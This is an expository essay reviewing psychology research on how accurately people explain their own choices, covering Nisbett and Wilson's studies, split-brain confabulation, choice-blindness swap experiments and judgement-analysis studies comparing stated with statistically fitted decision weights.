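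Yet people gave other explanations, typically "It just dawned on me." A psychology professor described imagining monkeys swinging from trees. After persistent questioning, slightly less than a third mentioned the moving cord, and even they may not have been remembering its effect. Maier had found that twirling a weight on a cord helped no one, and he showed some people this useless hint before the real one. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the real one had played any part. A weight on a cord looks more like the solution than a swaying cord does, so it seems a more plausible source of the idea.

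### Influences that did nothing

In three of the studies, the planted factor had no detectable effect, but people reported one anyway. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out changed readers' average rating of how moving the passage was by less than a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. But 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

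The average effect of zero probably doesn't hide large effects in opposite directions here, although it could with Ruth's letters. If the 86% were right, the other 14% would have had to be moved about six times as far in the other direction to cancel them out. It is more likely that most of the 86% were wrong, or that they were politely agreeing with a question that seemed to expect a yes, which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge is possible.

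People did better in one case. Ninety students watched a documentary, some with a power saw running in the hall outside and some with the projector out of focus. Neither distraction affected their ratings of the film. Most of those who watched the blurred picture correctly said that it hadn't lowered their ratings, though 27% said it had lowered at least one. Of those who heard the saw, 55% said the noise had lowered at least one rating.

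In another experiment by Nisbett and Wilson, students watched one of two versions of an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. He was friendly in one and cold and rigid in the other, but his appearance, mannerisms and accent were essentially the same in both. Most students who saw the friendly version found these three traits attractive, while most who saw the cold version found them irritating. Students in both groups denied that how much they liked the teacher had affected these ratings. Those who saw the cold version said instead that his appearance, mannerisms and accent had made them dislike him.

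Nisbett and Wilson conclude that these students had cause and effect exactly backwards. The experiment does show that the teacher's coldness affected how students heard his accent, so those who denied this were mostly wrong. But the experiment didn't vary his accent, so it can't show that the accent had no effect on how much they liked him. A student irritated by both his coldness and his accent could have been right that the accent made them like him less.

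### What an outsider would have guessed

Nisbett and Wilson also compare participants' explanations with the guesses of outsiders. In work they describe, Bibb Latané and John Darley found that a person is less likely to help someone in distress as the number of bystanders grows. Latané and Darley asked participants about this subtly, directly, tactfully and bluntly, but they always insisted that the other people present had made no difference. Outsiders who heard the experiments described also said that the presence of others would make no difference. In the word-pair study, outsiders' guesses about which cues would work resembled the students' reports about which had worked, and both were slightly less accurate than chance.

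Nisbett and Nancy Bellows ran the most elaborate comparison. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The experimenters independently varied five factors. Four were in the file: whether the applicant was attractive, had superb academic credentials, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, and had been in a serious car accident. The fifth was whether the reader expected to meet her. The women rated how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible she seemed, then said how each factor had influenced each rating. Observers who never saw the file answered general questions, such as how knowing that someone was attractive would affect how much they liked her.

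The table shows how closely the women's reports correlated with the measured effects and with the observers' guesses. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

| Rating | Reports and measured effects | Reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
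| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Both the women and the observers correctly identified what influenced the women's ratings of intelligence, a trait for which everyone knows credentials should count. The observers' guesses correlated 0.98 with the measured effects. For the other ratings, both groups made much the same mistakes.

Nisbett and Wilson draw three conclusions from the whole body of evidence:

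1. People often can't report accurately how particular stimuli affected responses that depend on inference. Sometimes they can't report that the stimulus existed, that they responded to it, or that any inference took place. Their accuracy is so poor that whatever introspective access they have isn't enough to make their reports generally correct or reliable.
2. When people report such effects, they may not be consulting a memory of the process. They may instead rely on implicit theories, held beforehand, about what causes what. They report an influence if the stimulus seems a plausible cause of the response, and deny one if it doesn't.
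3. Such reports are sometimes correct, but even then the reason isn't direct introspective awareness. The person has applied a causal theory that happens to be correct in that case.

The evidence for the first conclusion is good, at least for the kinds of influence Nisbett and Wilson studied. The second is a reasonable explanation of why outsiders make the same mistakes. The third is a much stronger claim, yet they state it without the "may" they used in the second. The intelligence ratings show that people can be right without introspection, but they can't show that the women used none, because the observers were so accurate that the women could hardly have done better.

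The low correlations are also imprecise, because each one compares only five pairs of averages, one for each factor in the file. If one treats the five factors as a sample, the usual 95% interval around a correlation of 0.11 runs from about −0.86 to 0.90, which includes no accuracy at all but also high accuracy.

### Groups and individuals

Smith and Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that Nisbett and Wilson define causality in a way that denies people access to it. The right answer about the effect of the spilled coffee comes from comparing women who read about it with women who didn't, but each woman was in only one group and never saw that comparison. Smith and Miller also argued that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests. When they reanalysed Nisbett and Bellows's data, they found what they considered clear evidence that the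 women had access to their own mental processes.

In another experiment in the review, Nisbett and Stanley Schachter gave people increasingly strong electric shocks. Some had first taken a dummy pill that they were told would cause palpitations and trembling. These people tolerated four times as much current as the comparison group, supposedly because they blamed the pill for their symptoms. Only 3 of 12 said afterwards that they had made this connection. A typical answer was that the person had built radios as a boy and was perhaps used to shocks. A reader of Yvain's blog post *The limits of introspection* raised a similar problem with this experiment, asking whether the pill might have affected only those 3, in which case all 12 would have been right.

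If the other nine took no more current than the comparison group, the remaining three would have had to average thirteen times as much for the whole group to average four times as much. That seems unlikely, but ruling it out would require individual figures.

So the objection holds for any one person, but it doesn't defend the reports as a whole. The probability of necessity puts a minimum on how many people a factor influenced without identifying them, so if virtually everyone denies its influence, many of them must be wrong. A shopper who can't know what she would have chosen from a different arrangement could say that she doesn't know instead of denying the influence.

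### Process and content

Smith and Miller's other main objection is that the claim can't be proved false, partly because Nisbett and Wilson never define the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. The psychologist Peter White, who replied to Nisbett and Wilson in 1980 and returned to the subject in 1988, also thought the line between process and content was unclear. Nisbett and Wilson count what a person felt, planned or attended to as content, which makes it hard to tell what counts as process. When Maier's professor reported picturing swinging monkeys, they accepted that the image might have helped him but classed it as an intermediate result of the process, a label they could apply to any step a person reported.

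Nisbett and Wilson's third conclusion is very hard to refute, even with an observer control, which requires no definition of a process. They explain in advance why people could do better than observers without refuting it. A person may know that she has always hated being slapped on the back, may share the tastes of her own generation, or may remember that she wasn't paying attention to something. In each case, they argue, her advantage comes from access to content. Smith and Miller's complaint about the conclusion therefore seems fair.

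Someone who only wants to know whether Ruth's explanation is true has less reason to care what its source is called. Her answer is useful if her memory of what she was attending to makes her more accurate than her neighbour. Adam Morris and colleagues have since obtained more favourable results by asking people about the attributes of the options they chose between.

### When and how to ask

In their 2014 critical review, *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, Ben Newell and David Shanks argued that researchers often conclude that people are unaware of an influence because the researchers asked too late, or their questions were not sensitive enough to detect what people knew. Most of Nisbett and Wilson's participants answered within minutes or seconds, so delay is a smaller problem for their studies than for many later ones.

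It is a bigger problem for a study of insomnia by Michael Storms and Nisbett. People who were told that a dummy pill would keep them alert reported falling asleep 28% faster than before, and those who were told it would relax them reported taking 42% longer. The theory was that the first group blamed the pill for their restlessness and stopped worrying about it, while the second group concluded that they must be unusually upset. In interviews after the experiment, participants attributed the change to exams, girlfriends and roommates, and insisted that they had forgotten about the pills after taking them. It is hard for people to notice why they are falling asleep, and even harder to remember the reason later. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon preferred reports given while people are still working on a task.

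The wording of the question affected the answers even within Nisbett and Wilson's own data. Almost no student mentioned the word pairs unprompted, but a third accepted their influence when asked about them. In the stocking study, a direct question about position produced only denials. Forgetting is therefore a poor explanation for the denials, but Nisbett and Wilson grant that people may have denied the effect to avoid looking foolish. The question may also have been about the wrong thing. If shoppers favoured whatever they looked at last, position mattered only because it set the order of looking. A shopper who believed "I kept looking and liked the last one best" would have had a good explanation, and could still have said no when asked about position.

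*Behavioral Priming* (Doyen, Klein and colleagues, 2012) shows how much the method of asking can matter. The study repeated a famous experiment in which people walked more slowly down a corridor after unscrambling sentences containing words about old age. In the original, only 1 of 19 participants seemed aware of the influence. Doyen and colleagues tested 120 students, gave half of them the old-age words, and timed their walking with infrared sensors. Only four of those who had seen the words said that the sentences had to do with old people. But when asked which of four pictures of social groups the words might have referred to, those students chose the elderly person more often than chance would predict, so some of them had evidently noticed more than they volunteered.

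The words also had no detectable effect on walking speed. Almost all the students said they saw no link between the sentences and how they had walked, and the sensor data supported them. In a second experiment, Doyen and colleagues led half of the experimenters to expect the words to slow people down and the other half to expect the words to speed people up. The sensors recorded slower walking after the old-age words only when the experimenter expected it. A participant in that group who attributed her slow walk to something about the experimenter would have given a better explanation than the original researchers did.

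## Explanations of choices the person did not make

Experimenters who plant a cause of people's decisions can estimate how many people are wrong about it, but can rarely tell which ones. They can avoid this problem by asking a person to explain a choice she never made, or an action whose trigger she could not have known. If her explanation fits only the choice she didn't make, they can tell it is false without estimating how strongly anything influenced her.

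### The chicken and the shovel

Surgeons have treated some people with severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the large bundle of nerve fibres that connects the two halves, or hemispheres, of the brain. Each hemisphere receives what appears on the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand, and speech depends mainly on the left one. An experimenter can therefore show these "split-brain" patients something that reaches the right hemisphere but not the hemisphere that does the talking. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga worked with such patients for decades. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* and Weber State University's *An Experiment with a Split-Brain Subject* describe his best-known demonstration:

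1. A patient saw two pictures. A chicken claw reached only his left hemisphere, and a snow scene reached only his right.
2. He then looked at a set of cards, which both hemispheres could see, and pointed to the ones that matched. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel.
3. The experimenter asked him why he had picked them.
4. He said it was simple. The claw went with the chicken, and he needed a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

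He correctly explained why he chose the chicken. But his left hand had picked the shovel because of the snow, and his left hemisphere had no information about the snow. It did have information about the claw, the chicken and his hand pointing at a shovel, and his answer fit all three. "I don't know" would have been a more accurate explanation for the shovel. In an account on a Planetary Society website, Gazzaniga attributes the answer to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere that is always trying to explain our actions.

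One trial is weak evidence that the snow was the cause, but many others are like it. *Split-Brain*, a 2020 review, describes patients who seemed unaware that anything had appeared on their left, yet picked out the correct object with their left hand. One of them, Joe, drew a cowboy hat with his left hand after the word "Texas" appeared on that side, and his comments showed that he didn't know why. In *A little history goes a long way*, a patient whose right hemisphere receives the command to stand up explains that he needed to stretch.

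A single clear case is enough to prove that someone can fluently explain an action without access to its cause, but it can't show how often people with intact brains do so. About a dozen patients have been the subjects of many studies, according to Discover's *the last of the split brain patients*, and all of them had epilepsy severe enough to need brain surgery. *The corpus callosum and creativity revisited* notes that patients also develop other ways of sharing information between the hemispheres over time, so both hemispheres have the same information in most everyday situations.

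*Reason and less* adds that split-brain confabulation may differ from ordinary failures to report a cause more than it resembles them. An employer who favours an attractive applicant has seen the applicant's face and is unaware only of its effect on the decision, whereas the split-brain patient's left hemisphere never received the snow scene.

### Swapping the photograph

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to get false explanations from people with intact brains. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. For six of the pairs they also asked for reasons, and they had swapped the photographs in three of those six.

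The experimenter held up two photographs, each with a card hidden behind it that showed the other face. When the participant pointed to one, the experimenter laid both face down and slid the hidden card across the table, covering the original with his sleeve. The participant picked up the card, which showed the woman she had just rejected, and explained why she had chosen that face.

Johansson and colleagues excluded two people who saw how a clumsily performed trick worked. The other participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps (13%) as they happened. Even people who had unlimited time to look at dissimilar faces noticed at most 27%. Afterwards, the experimenters asked increasingly pointed questions, described the trick, and let anyone who claimed to have noticed it pick out the swapped photographs. Participants detected at most 26% of all swaps, counting every kind of detection, including by people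 who also picked out unswapped photographs. Of the participants who had noticed nothing, 84% said they would notice if someone played such a trick on them.

Raters compared the explanations people gave after a swap with those they gave for their real choices, without knowing which were which. They found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty, or in how often people laughed or could give no reason. After a swap, people were more likely to question their own motives, but they did so in only 5% of cases.

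Some of the explanations were certainly false, such as when someone who had chosen a blonde woman was shown a photograph of a dark-haired woman instead and praised her dark hair. Others could only be about the original choice, such as when someone mentioned the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they were shown. In those cases, the original choice still influenced the answer. An answer like "she has a nice face" could apply to either woman, so we can't tell from it where the reason came from.

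Johansson and colleagues called the failure to notice a swap "choice blindness". Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006) thought no empirical research programme was continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work, and in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* they presented the method as a way to do so. Johansson's doctoral thesis, *Choice Blindness* (2006), reports that people also noticed no more than a third of swaps when they chose between consumer goods by taste or smell. Researchers have since swapped the stated preferences of data annotators and language models.

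*Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* (Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach, 2014) tested whether people explain choices they did not make because they have forgotten their real ones. In the study, 88 people rated how sympathetic they found 20 faces on a ten-point scale. The researchers changed three of each person's ratings by three points, then showed people their ratings and asked for reasons. People noticed 107 of the 264 alterations. Later, after learning that some ratings were false, they tried to recall the originals. They recalled 46% of the altered ratings exactly, about the same as for unaltered ones, and gave the false rating in only about 3% of cases. Their recall was slightly worse for alterations they had missed than for those they had noticed, but the difference could easily be chance.

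So most people who accepted a false rating could still give a rating close to their true one. They may have rated the face afresh rather than remembered their first rating, since people who rate the same face twice often give similar numbers. Either way, people can accept a false record of a judgement for a minute or two and still hold the original judgement.

### Political opinions

People might be harder to fool about politics than about a trivial choice, such as which of two strangers is prettier. Hall's group tested this in Sweden in 2010 by altering people's answers to a political survey, and the false answers shifted how people said they would vote. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (2017), Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues adapted the survey for Argentina's 2015 presidential election.

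In downtown Buenos Aires, three trained magicians asked 56 people how far they agreed with 12 political statements. While each person filled in the form, the magician prepared a second one with some answers reversed, swapped the two, and asked the person to justify some of the answers. People noticed 53 of the 131 reversed answers they discussed, or 40%. Those who noticed thought they had made a mistake, and nobody suspected a trick. The magician then added up the false answers to show that the person really favoured the other candidate. Nobody who had named a candidate switched.

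Rieznik and colleagues also ran an online version with far more participants, but they didn't ask for explanations, so it provides less evidence about them. They showed people four of their answers, two of them altered, and asked how confident they were in each and whether they would like to change it. People left 55% of the altered answers as they were, but were less confident in these than in their real answers. Rieznik and colleagues call this unconscious detection. But the altered answers always appeared just on the other side of the midpoint, so people who had felt strongly were shown a lukewarm opinion. They may have expressed less confidence simply because lukewarm opinions seem uncertain. Some may also have consciously doubted the altered answers but not thought it worth changing them.

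### Why people accept a false choice confidently

Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021) suggest in *People confabulate with high confidence* that people work out what they chose by combining their own record of the decision with outside information, and rely more on the outside information when their own record is weak. To test this using evidence of each choice that didn't come from the person, they recorded the brain activity of 30 people who were looking at a superimposed face and spiral and were free to concentrate on either. A computer program inferred from the recordings which image each person had attended to. The screen then showed this as the person's choice, but in a quarter of the trials it deliberately showed the opposite. Finally, people reported which image they had attended to and how sure they were.

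Their reports agreed with the program 71% of the time when the screen also agreed with it, and 57% of the time when the screen disagreed. People were more likely to accept a false screen when the brain signal had been weak and variable, and the signal was less consistent when they accepted it confidently than when they accepted it hesitantly. After a false screen, confident reports were less accurate (46%) than unconfident ones (66%), whereas confident reports are usually more accurate.

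The program made mistakes, though. It was right about 78% of the time in trials where the experimenters had told people what to attend to. If it did equally well in the main experiment, then in 22% of the supposedly false trials the screen was actually correct, and anyone who rightly agreed with it counted as confabulating. A rough correction is possible if these mistakes were independent of everything else. Write c for the probability that a person reports her real choice when the screen agrees with it, and d for the probability that she does so when the screen contradicts it. Then

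0.71 = 0.78c + 0.22(1 − d)

0.57 = 0.78d + 0.22(1 − c),

which gives c = 0.82 and d = 0.68. So people gave in to a really false screen about 32% of the time, rather than the 43% that the raw figures suggest. They also misreported their choice 18% of the time when the screen was right, so the false screen added about 14 points.

The same mistakes could help explain the odd confidence result. If people feel surer when the screen agrees with them, they will be confident in exactly those "false" trials where the program was wrong and the screen was right, and their correct answers will look like confident confabulations. Rebouillat and colleagues checked some practice trials and found that the signal was no weaker when the program was wrong. This supports their claim about weak signals but doesn't rule out this explanation of the confidence result. They had also warned people that the screen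 would sometimes be false, and they never asked for reasons, so the experiment is decent evidence about when people accept a false choice but only indirect evidence about how they justify one.

People can also make the opposite mistake. In *The right face at the wrong place*, Vogel, Hall and colleagues (2024) found that people who reached the outcome they wanted through an incorrect action often rejected that outcome, with very high confidence. This also suggests that people work out what they chose from outside signs, such as what their hands did.

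### Noticing a swap without mentioning it

Someone who notices a swap may keep quiet to avoid accusing the experimenter of cheating. According to The Psychologist, Johansson said that interviews with his participants had ruled this out. Later experiments suggest that people often notice a swap without reporting it, at least when the experiment is done on a computer.

In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (2014), Taya, Gupta and colleagues repeated the faces experiment on a computer with 32 people in Singapore. People reported 17% of the swaps at the time, close to the 13% in the original experiment, and only 12 people reported any. But when a questionnaire asked whether they had noticed any problems with the task, before anyone had told them about the swaps, another 12 described them, for a total of 24. Taya and colleagues caution that some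 of these late reports may be guesses.

Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tried to measure this silent noticing. In their first experiment, 41 people saw pairs of colour photographs and chose the one they thought had scored higher in a photography competition. Eight times per person, the computer swapped in the photograph they had rejected and asked them to explain their choice. Participants objected to 185 of the 328 swaps (56.4%). Afterwards, the researchers told them about the swaps and gave them a sheet showing all the pairs. Participants then identified 277 of the swaps (84.5%) and rarely picked a pair that the computer hadn't swapped. They identified 83% of the swaps they hadn't objected to at the time.

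Ten people never objected, yet they identified as many swaps as the others. Nine of them said they thought the swaps were part of the experiment. Eight said they had given reasons for choosing the photograph on the screen. Confabulation has to be sincere, so if they knew it was the wrong photograph, they weren't confabulating. They would have been closer to playing along, or to answering a different question, such as what is good about the picture.

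People's pupils also widened more on swapped trials than on ordinary ones, whether or not they said anything. Pupils widen with surprise, so Grassi and colleagues take this as further evidence that people noticed the swaps. But wider pupils don't prove awareness. Philip Pärnamets and colleagues had earlier found the same widening and attributed it to mental effort in people who hadn't noticed. The best test would be the swapped trials that people never identified, either at the time or later. The first experiment had usable pupil recordings for only 16 such trials, from 11 people, and the widening was small enough to be chance. In the second experiment, pupils did widen on such trials.

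Identifying a swap afterwards is also weaker evidence than it looks that someone noticed it at the time, because by then people knew there had been swaps. Someone who remembered explaining a photograph of a harbour, but still preferred the mountain next to it on the sheet, could work out that the computer had swapped them. Once told about the swaps, every participant also claimed to have noticed them, which may partly be hindsight bias. Grassi and colleagues got better evidence by asking an open question before telling anyone about the swaps. Thirty of the 41 participants mentioned the swaps in reply, including at least three of the ten who had never objected.

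Grassi and colleagues also used eight swaps, whereas Johansson and colleagues used three, and people grow more suspicious each time. Only 10 of the 41 objected at the first swap, though 31 identified it later, perhaps because the next seven had made them think again. The lack of sleight of hand matters too, because a person who sees the wrong picture on a screen can blame the computer or her own typing, as many did, while a person who has watched someone slide her chosen photograph across a table has good reason to trust the card over her memory. Finally, Grassi and colleagues counted a reason that clearly referred to the original picture as a sign of noticing, whereas Johansson and colleagues put such reasons in a separate category, so the 56% and the 13% don't measure quite the same thing.

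The second experiment is a fairer comparison with Johansson's, because its 23 participants also chose between black-and-white photographs of women's faces. They objected to 60% of the swaps, but afterwards identified only 43.5% of all swaps and only 29% of those they had not objected to. Grassi and colleagues combine the two experiments to estimate that people had silently noticed about two thirds of the swaps they didn't mention, but the figure was 83% in the first experiment and 29% in the second.

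The 29% is probably too low, since people later identified only 53% of the swaps they had objected to aloud. They also wrongly picked unswapped pairs about 9% of the time. If silently noticed swaps were as easy to identify as those objected to aloud, people had noticed roughly half of the swaps they let pass. A similar correction to the 2005 results raises the share of swaps noticed from 26% to perhaps 40%. That is a guess, but it suggests that silent noticing accounts for much of choice blindness on computers and less of it when a skilled conjuror makes the swaps.

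Petitmengin and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the swapping procedure, but for some choices an interviewer first guided the participant through recalling how she had made the choice. People noticed more of the swaps after this guidance, so careful recall seems to recover, or at least strengthen, a memory of which face the person chose. Grassi and colleagues cite the result as evidence that people miss swaps when they aren't paying attention. It is weaker evidence that the guided descriptions of the decision were accurate, because a person who has spent several minutes talking about one face can notice that it has been swapped even if everything she said about why she liked it was wrong.

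### From false choices to genuine ones

Johansson and colleagues mention a radical reading of their results. If people explain a choice they didn't make as easily as one they did, perhaps they normally make up their reasons, and anyone who claims an explanation is accurate has to argue for it. Rebouillat and colleagues lean toward this view. They argue that the two kinds of explanation sound alike because people's own record is often weak in both cases, so they base their reasons on whatever is in front of them.

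The swaps alone don't show that people explain their genuine choices in the same way. Suppose a man chooses a woman's photograph because of her smile. If he gets the right photograph back and says "her smile", he may be remembering his reason or just describing what he sees. If he gets a different woman's photograph, only what he sees can give him a reason that fits it. The experiment shows that people can produce a fluent reason just by looking at the photograph, but they may do this only when memory fails them. Johansson and colleagues could tell that some explanations of swapped choices were certainly false and that others were certainly about the original photograph, but they couldn't do this for explanations of genuine choices.

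In both of Grassi's experiments, people were also less likely to object to a swap when they had been unsure of their choice, so the swaps that people miss are not a fair sample of their choices. Someone who barely preferred one face may have had no reason worth remembering. People are harder to fool when the options are familiar. Grassi and colleagues cite an experiment in which children choosing between well-known chocolate brands noticed about 85% of swaps.

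Ruth knows which job she took, so nobody could convince her that she had gone to work for the insurer. She may be wrong only about why she took the job she did. We can't tell from the swapped photographs how likely that is, but people explaining the wrong photograph sounded just as sure and gave just as much detail as people explaining the one they had chosen. That gives her friend a reason not to be swayed by how sure she sounds or how much detail she gives.

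## Stated reasons compared with a model of the person's choices

Experiments with swapped photographs show that people can explain choices they never made, but they don't measure how accurately people explain their real choices. To measure that, a researcher can ask someone to choose many times between options whose attributes vary independently. The researcher then uses a statistical model to estimate the person's decision weights, meaning how strongly each attribute affects their choices, and compares these with the weights the person reports. Because each person sees both good and bad values of every attribute, the method avoids Smith and Miller's objection that people can't report a difference between groups.

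### Forty pairs of jobs

Suppose Ruth makes 40 choices between pairs of imaginary jobs. In each pair, three advantages are divided between the two jobs: higher pay, more interesting work and a location closer to home. They are divided in four different ways, and each division appears in ten pairs.

| The better-paid job is also | Times Ruth takes it, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| More interesting and closer | 10 |
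| More interesting but further away | 9 |
| Duller but closer | 8 |
| Duller and further away | 7 |

Ruth takes the better-paid job in 34 of 40 choices, the more interesting one in 24 and the closer one in 22. If an attribute had no influence, she would take the job that was better on it half the time. So doubling each share of the 40 choices and subtracting one gives a weight of 0 for no influence and 1 for an attribute that always decides. Her weights are 0.70 for salary, 0.20 for interest and 0.10 for distance.

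These weights reproduce the table. When salary favours one job and both other attributes favour the other, the better-paid job has a net advantage of 0.70 − 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.40, so the person is predicted to choose it (1 + 0.40)/2 of the time, or seven times out of ten. The calculation works only because the attributes vary independently. If the better-paid job had always been further away, nobody could tell whether the person chose it for the pay or the distance.

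Suppose Ruth divides 100 points among the attributes according to how much they mattered, and gives 60 to interest, 30 to distance and 10 to salary. The correlation between her points and the fitted weights is −0.70, so she has it badly wrong. If she instead gives salary 50, interest 30 and distance 20, the correlation is 0.98, even though she has understated the importance of salary by a good deal. Spreading the points too evenly in this way barely lowers the correlation.

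The fitted weights describe the pattern in Ruth's choices, but quite different ways of thinking could produce the same pattern. Doherty, Stewart and Holzworth (2021) say that hundreds of studies have found such models useful even if the models don't match the mental steps behind a judgement.

### Doctors and room-mates

In a 1971 review of early studies, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein noted that people tend to overestimate the importance of minor attributes and underestimate that of a few major ones. *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management* (Harries, 1995) describes their review and many similar studies. In one from 1970, 131 students were given four pieces of information to use in rating nations. Almost all (98%) said they had used all four, but the models showed only 26% doing so. Some of the others may have used a piece of information too slightly for the statistics to detect, though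 that would have to be true of many students to explain the gap.

Stated weights did worse in a study of 89 doctors assessing arthritis patients. Weights fitted to a doctor's judgements accounted for 73% of the variation in those judgements on average, while the doctor's own stated weights accounted for 39%. Giving every attribute the same weight accounted for 41%, and did better than the stated weights for 49 of the 89 doctors.

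People's stated weights predicted their judgments better when there were fewer attributes. In 1975, Cook and Stewart tried seven ways of asking for weights and found little difference between them. When people judged applications for financial aid on three attributes, their stated weights accounted for 72 to 76% of the variation in their judgments, compared with 79 to 83% for fitted weights. When they judged graduate school applications on seven attributes, stated weights accounted for 49 to 58% and fitted weights for 67 to 76%. The two tasks differed in other ways too, so the number of attributes may not fully explain the difference in results.

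Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty found evidence that people have more insight into their own judgments than they show when they state weights. In their 1989 study, 40 students assessed jobs described by 19 attributes, and the average correlation between stated and fitted weights was only 0.20. But when the students saw everyone's fitted weights, they picked out their own far more often than chance would predict. Reilly and Doherty (1992), in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies*, found the same with students assessing possible room-mates, though the average correlations were higher, between about 0.4 and 0.7.

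This corrects the 1971 account, but Harries doubts that recognition is stronger evidence than the ratings were, because different people's weights are similar, which makes the results hard to interpret. A student could also pick out her own set of weights by remembering which attributes she had ignored, without knowing how much the others had counted. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* adds that 32 British family doctors were no better at identifying the weights they had stated than at identifying the weights fitted to their decisions. A doctor who fails to recognize her fitted weights may therefore just be bad at recognizing weights.

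In a second study, 30 family doctors chose which facts about a patient to look at before deciding on a prescription. Their ratings of each fact's importance reflected what they had looked at more than what had influenced their decisions. Ruth could likewise remember studying the map and conclude that the short walk mattered. The doctors' stated weights also varied less from doctor to doctor than their fitted weights did, as one would expect if they were partly describing how a doctor ought to decide. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's claim that people use general theories to explain their own behavior.

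Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, points out that such studies compare the weights a researcher infers from a person's decisions with the person's own description of those weights. Either the inference or the description can be wrong, so a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that the person lacks insight.

### A hundred homes or a hundred films

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tried to improve both exercises. Their five studies included 1,144 Americans recruited online, of whom 723 made choices and 421 watched someone else choose. In two studies, people made 100 choices between imaginary homes to rent, described by nine attributes such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. In a third, they made 100 choices between real films, also with nine attributes, and then had to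 watch the trailer for one of the films they had chosen.

The standard model gives each option a value by multiplying each attribute by its weight and adding up the results:

V(A) = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₉a₉.

The probability of choosing A over B is then

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(V(A) − V(B)))),

where β measures how consistently the person picks the option with the higher value.

Morris and colleagues also allowed for three shortcuts. A person might use only one attribute, count every attribute she cares about equally, or register only which option is better on each attribute, not by how much. The first two can't be combined, because using one attribute is an extreme case of counting some attributes equally and ignoring the rest. That leaves six possible methods, including the full weighted sum. A computer program estimated which method and weights best explained each person's choices.

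Afterwards, people read descriptions of the shortcuts, said how well each described what they had done, and reported how much they had cared about each attribute.

| | Homes, same pairs for everyone | Homes, new pairs for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Average correlation of reported and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
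| Named the whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

The correlations are high, and excluding people who used a single attribute lowers the averages only slightly. These people made up about half of the sample for homes and 15% for films. Each can score a perfect 1 just by naming that attribute, and most were able to name it. The averages also stay high when the calculation leaves out attributes that people said they had ignored.

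Morris and colleagues also report that stated and fitted weights differed by 0.12 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. This is less impressive because a person whose only nonzero weight is 1, for size, could report zero for all nine attributes and be off by an average of just 0.11.

The evidence about methods is weaker too. Participants correctly reported their method 39% of the time on average across the three studies, clearly better than the one in six expected from guessing randomly among the six methods. But 40% of them used the full weighted sum, so someone who always gave that answer would have been right about as often. People who used a shortcut were about twice as likely to report it as people who didn't, which is stronger evidence. Some of the apparent mistakes must also be the program's, because in simulations it identified the right shortcuts for roughly 80 to 90% of artificial choosers.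 Researchers can train a language model to use decision weights they know in advance, as *Self-Interpretability* (2025) discusses, but for people they can only estimate the weights.

These people may have done so much better than the doctors because doctors learn from textbooks which facts are supposed to matter and may report those, whereas nobody has been taught how much weight to give a kitchen. This is likelier than the explanation from Morris and colleagues, who blame the older studies for assuming that everybody used a weighted sum. That assumption can't account for the whole difference, because a weighted sum can perfectly describe a person who uses only one attribute by giving the others zero weight. Harries also tested whether the doctors' poor self-insight was a product of linear models like these, and rejected the idea.

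### Paid observers and pessimistic experts

Nisbett and Wilson's observers mostly had only a general description of the situation. Morris and colleagues had each observer watch all 100 choices made by one earlier participant, click on the same options, and then answer the same questions about that person. They paid observers according to their accuracy, but paid the original choosers nothing extra for being accurate about themselves. Comparing observers with choosers tests whether people could be working out their weights from their own behaviour, as well as whether they rely on shared theories.

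The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, lower than the choosers' by 0.17 and 0.25. Choosers were also 24 to 35% more likely than observers to name the whole method correctly, a gap of roughly 7 to 12 percentage points.

Morris and colleagues then asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. Their average prediction was a correlation of 0.44. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, with an average of 0.32. So the experts expected people to know less about their own weights than a paid stranger turned out to know. They predicted on average that 36% of people would name the whole method correctly, which was almost exactly right.

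### Whether the advantage comes from introspection

Morris and colleagues think introspection is the most plausible source of the choosers' advantage, but they don't claim to have proved it, and there are several reasons for caution.

The program estimated the weights from the choices alone, and the observers saw all of those choices, so a perfect observer would have matched the program. The observers fell short because people are poor at working out weights from a hundred choices. The choosers must have had something easier to use, which could have been awareness of how they were deciding or a better memory of choices they had worked through themselves.

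People might also have had private theories about their own preferences. A woman who knows she would hate a small home can report that size matters a lot to her without having observed anything about her last hundred choices. Morris and colleagues reply that people with more experience of renting homes or choosing films were no more accurate, and that observers who resembled the chooser in age, race and so on did no better than other observers. The first point has some force, but the second doesn't help much, because people of the same age and background can feel very differently about small homes.

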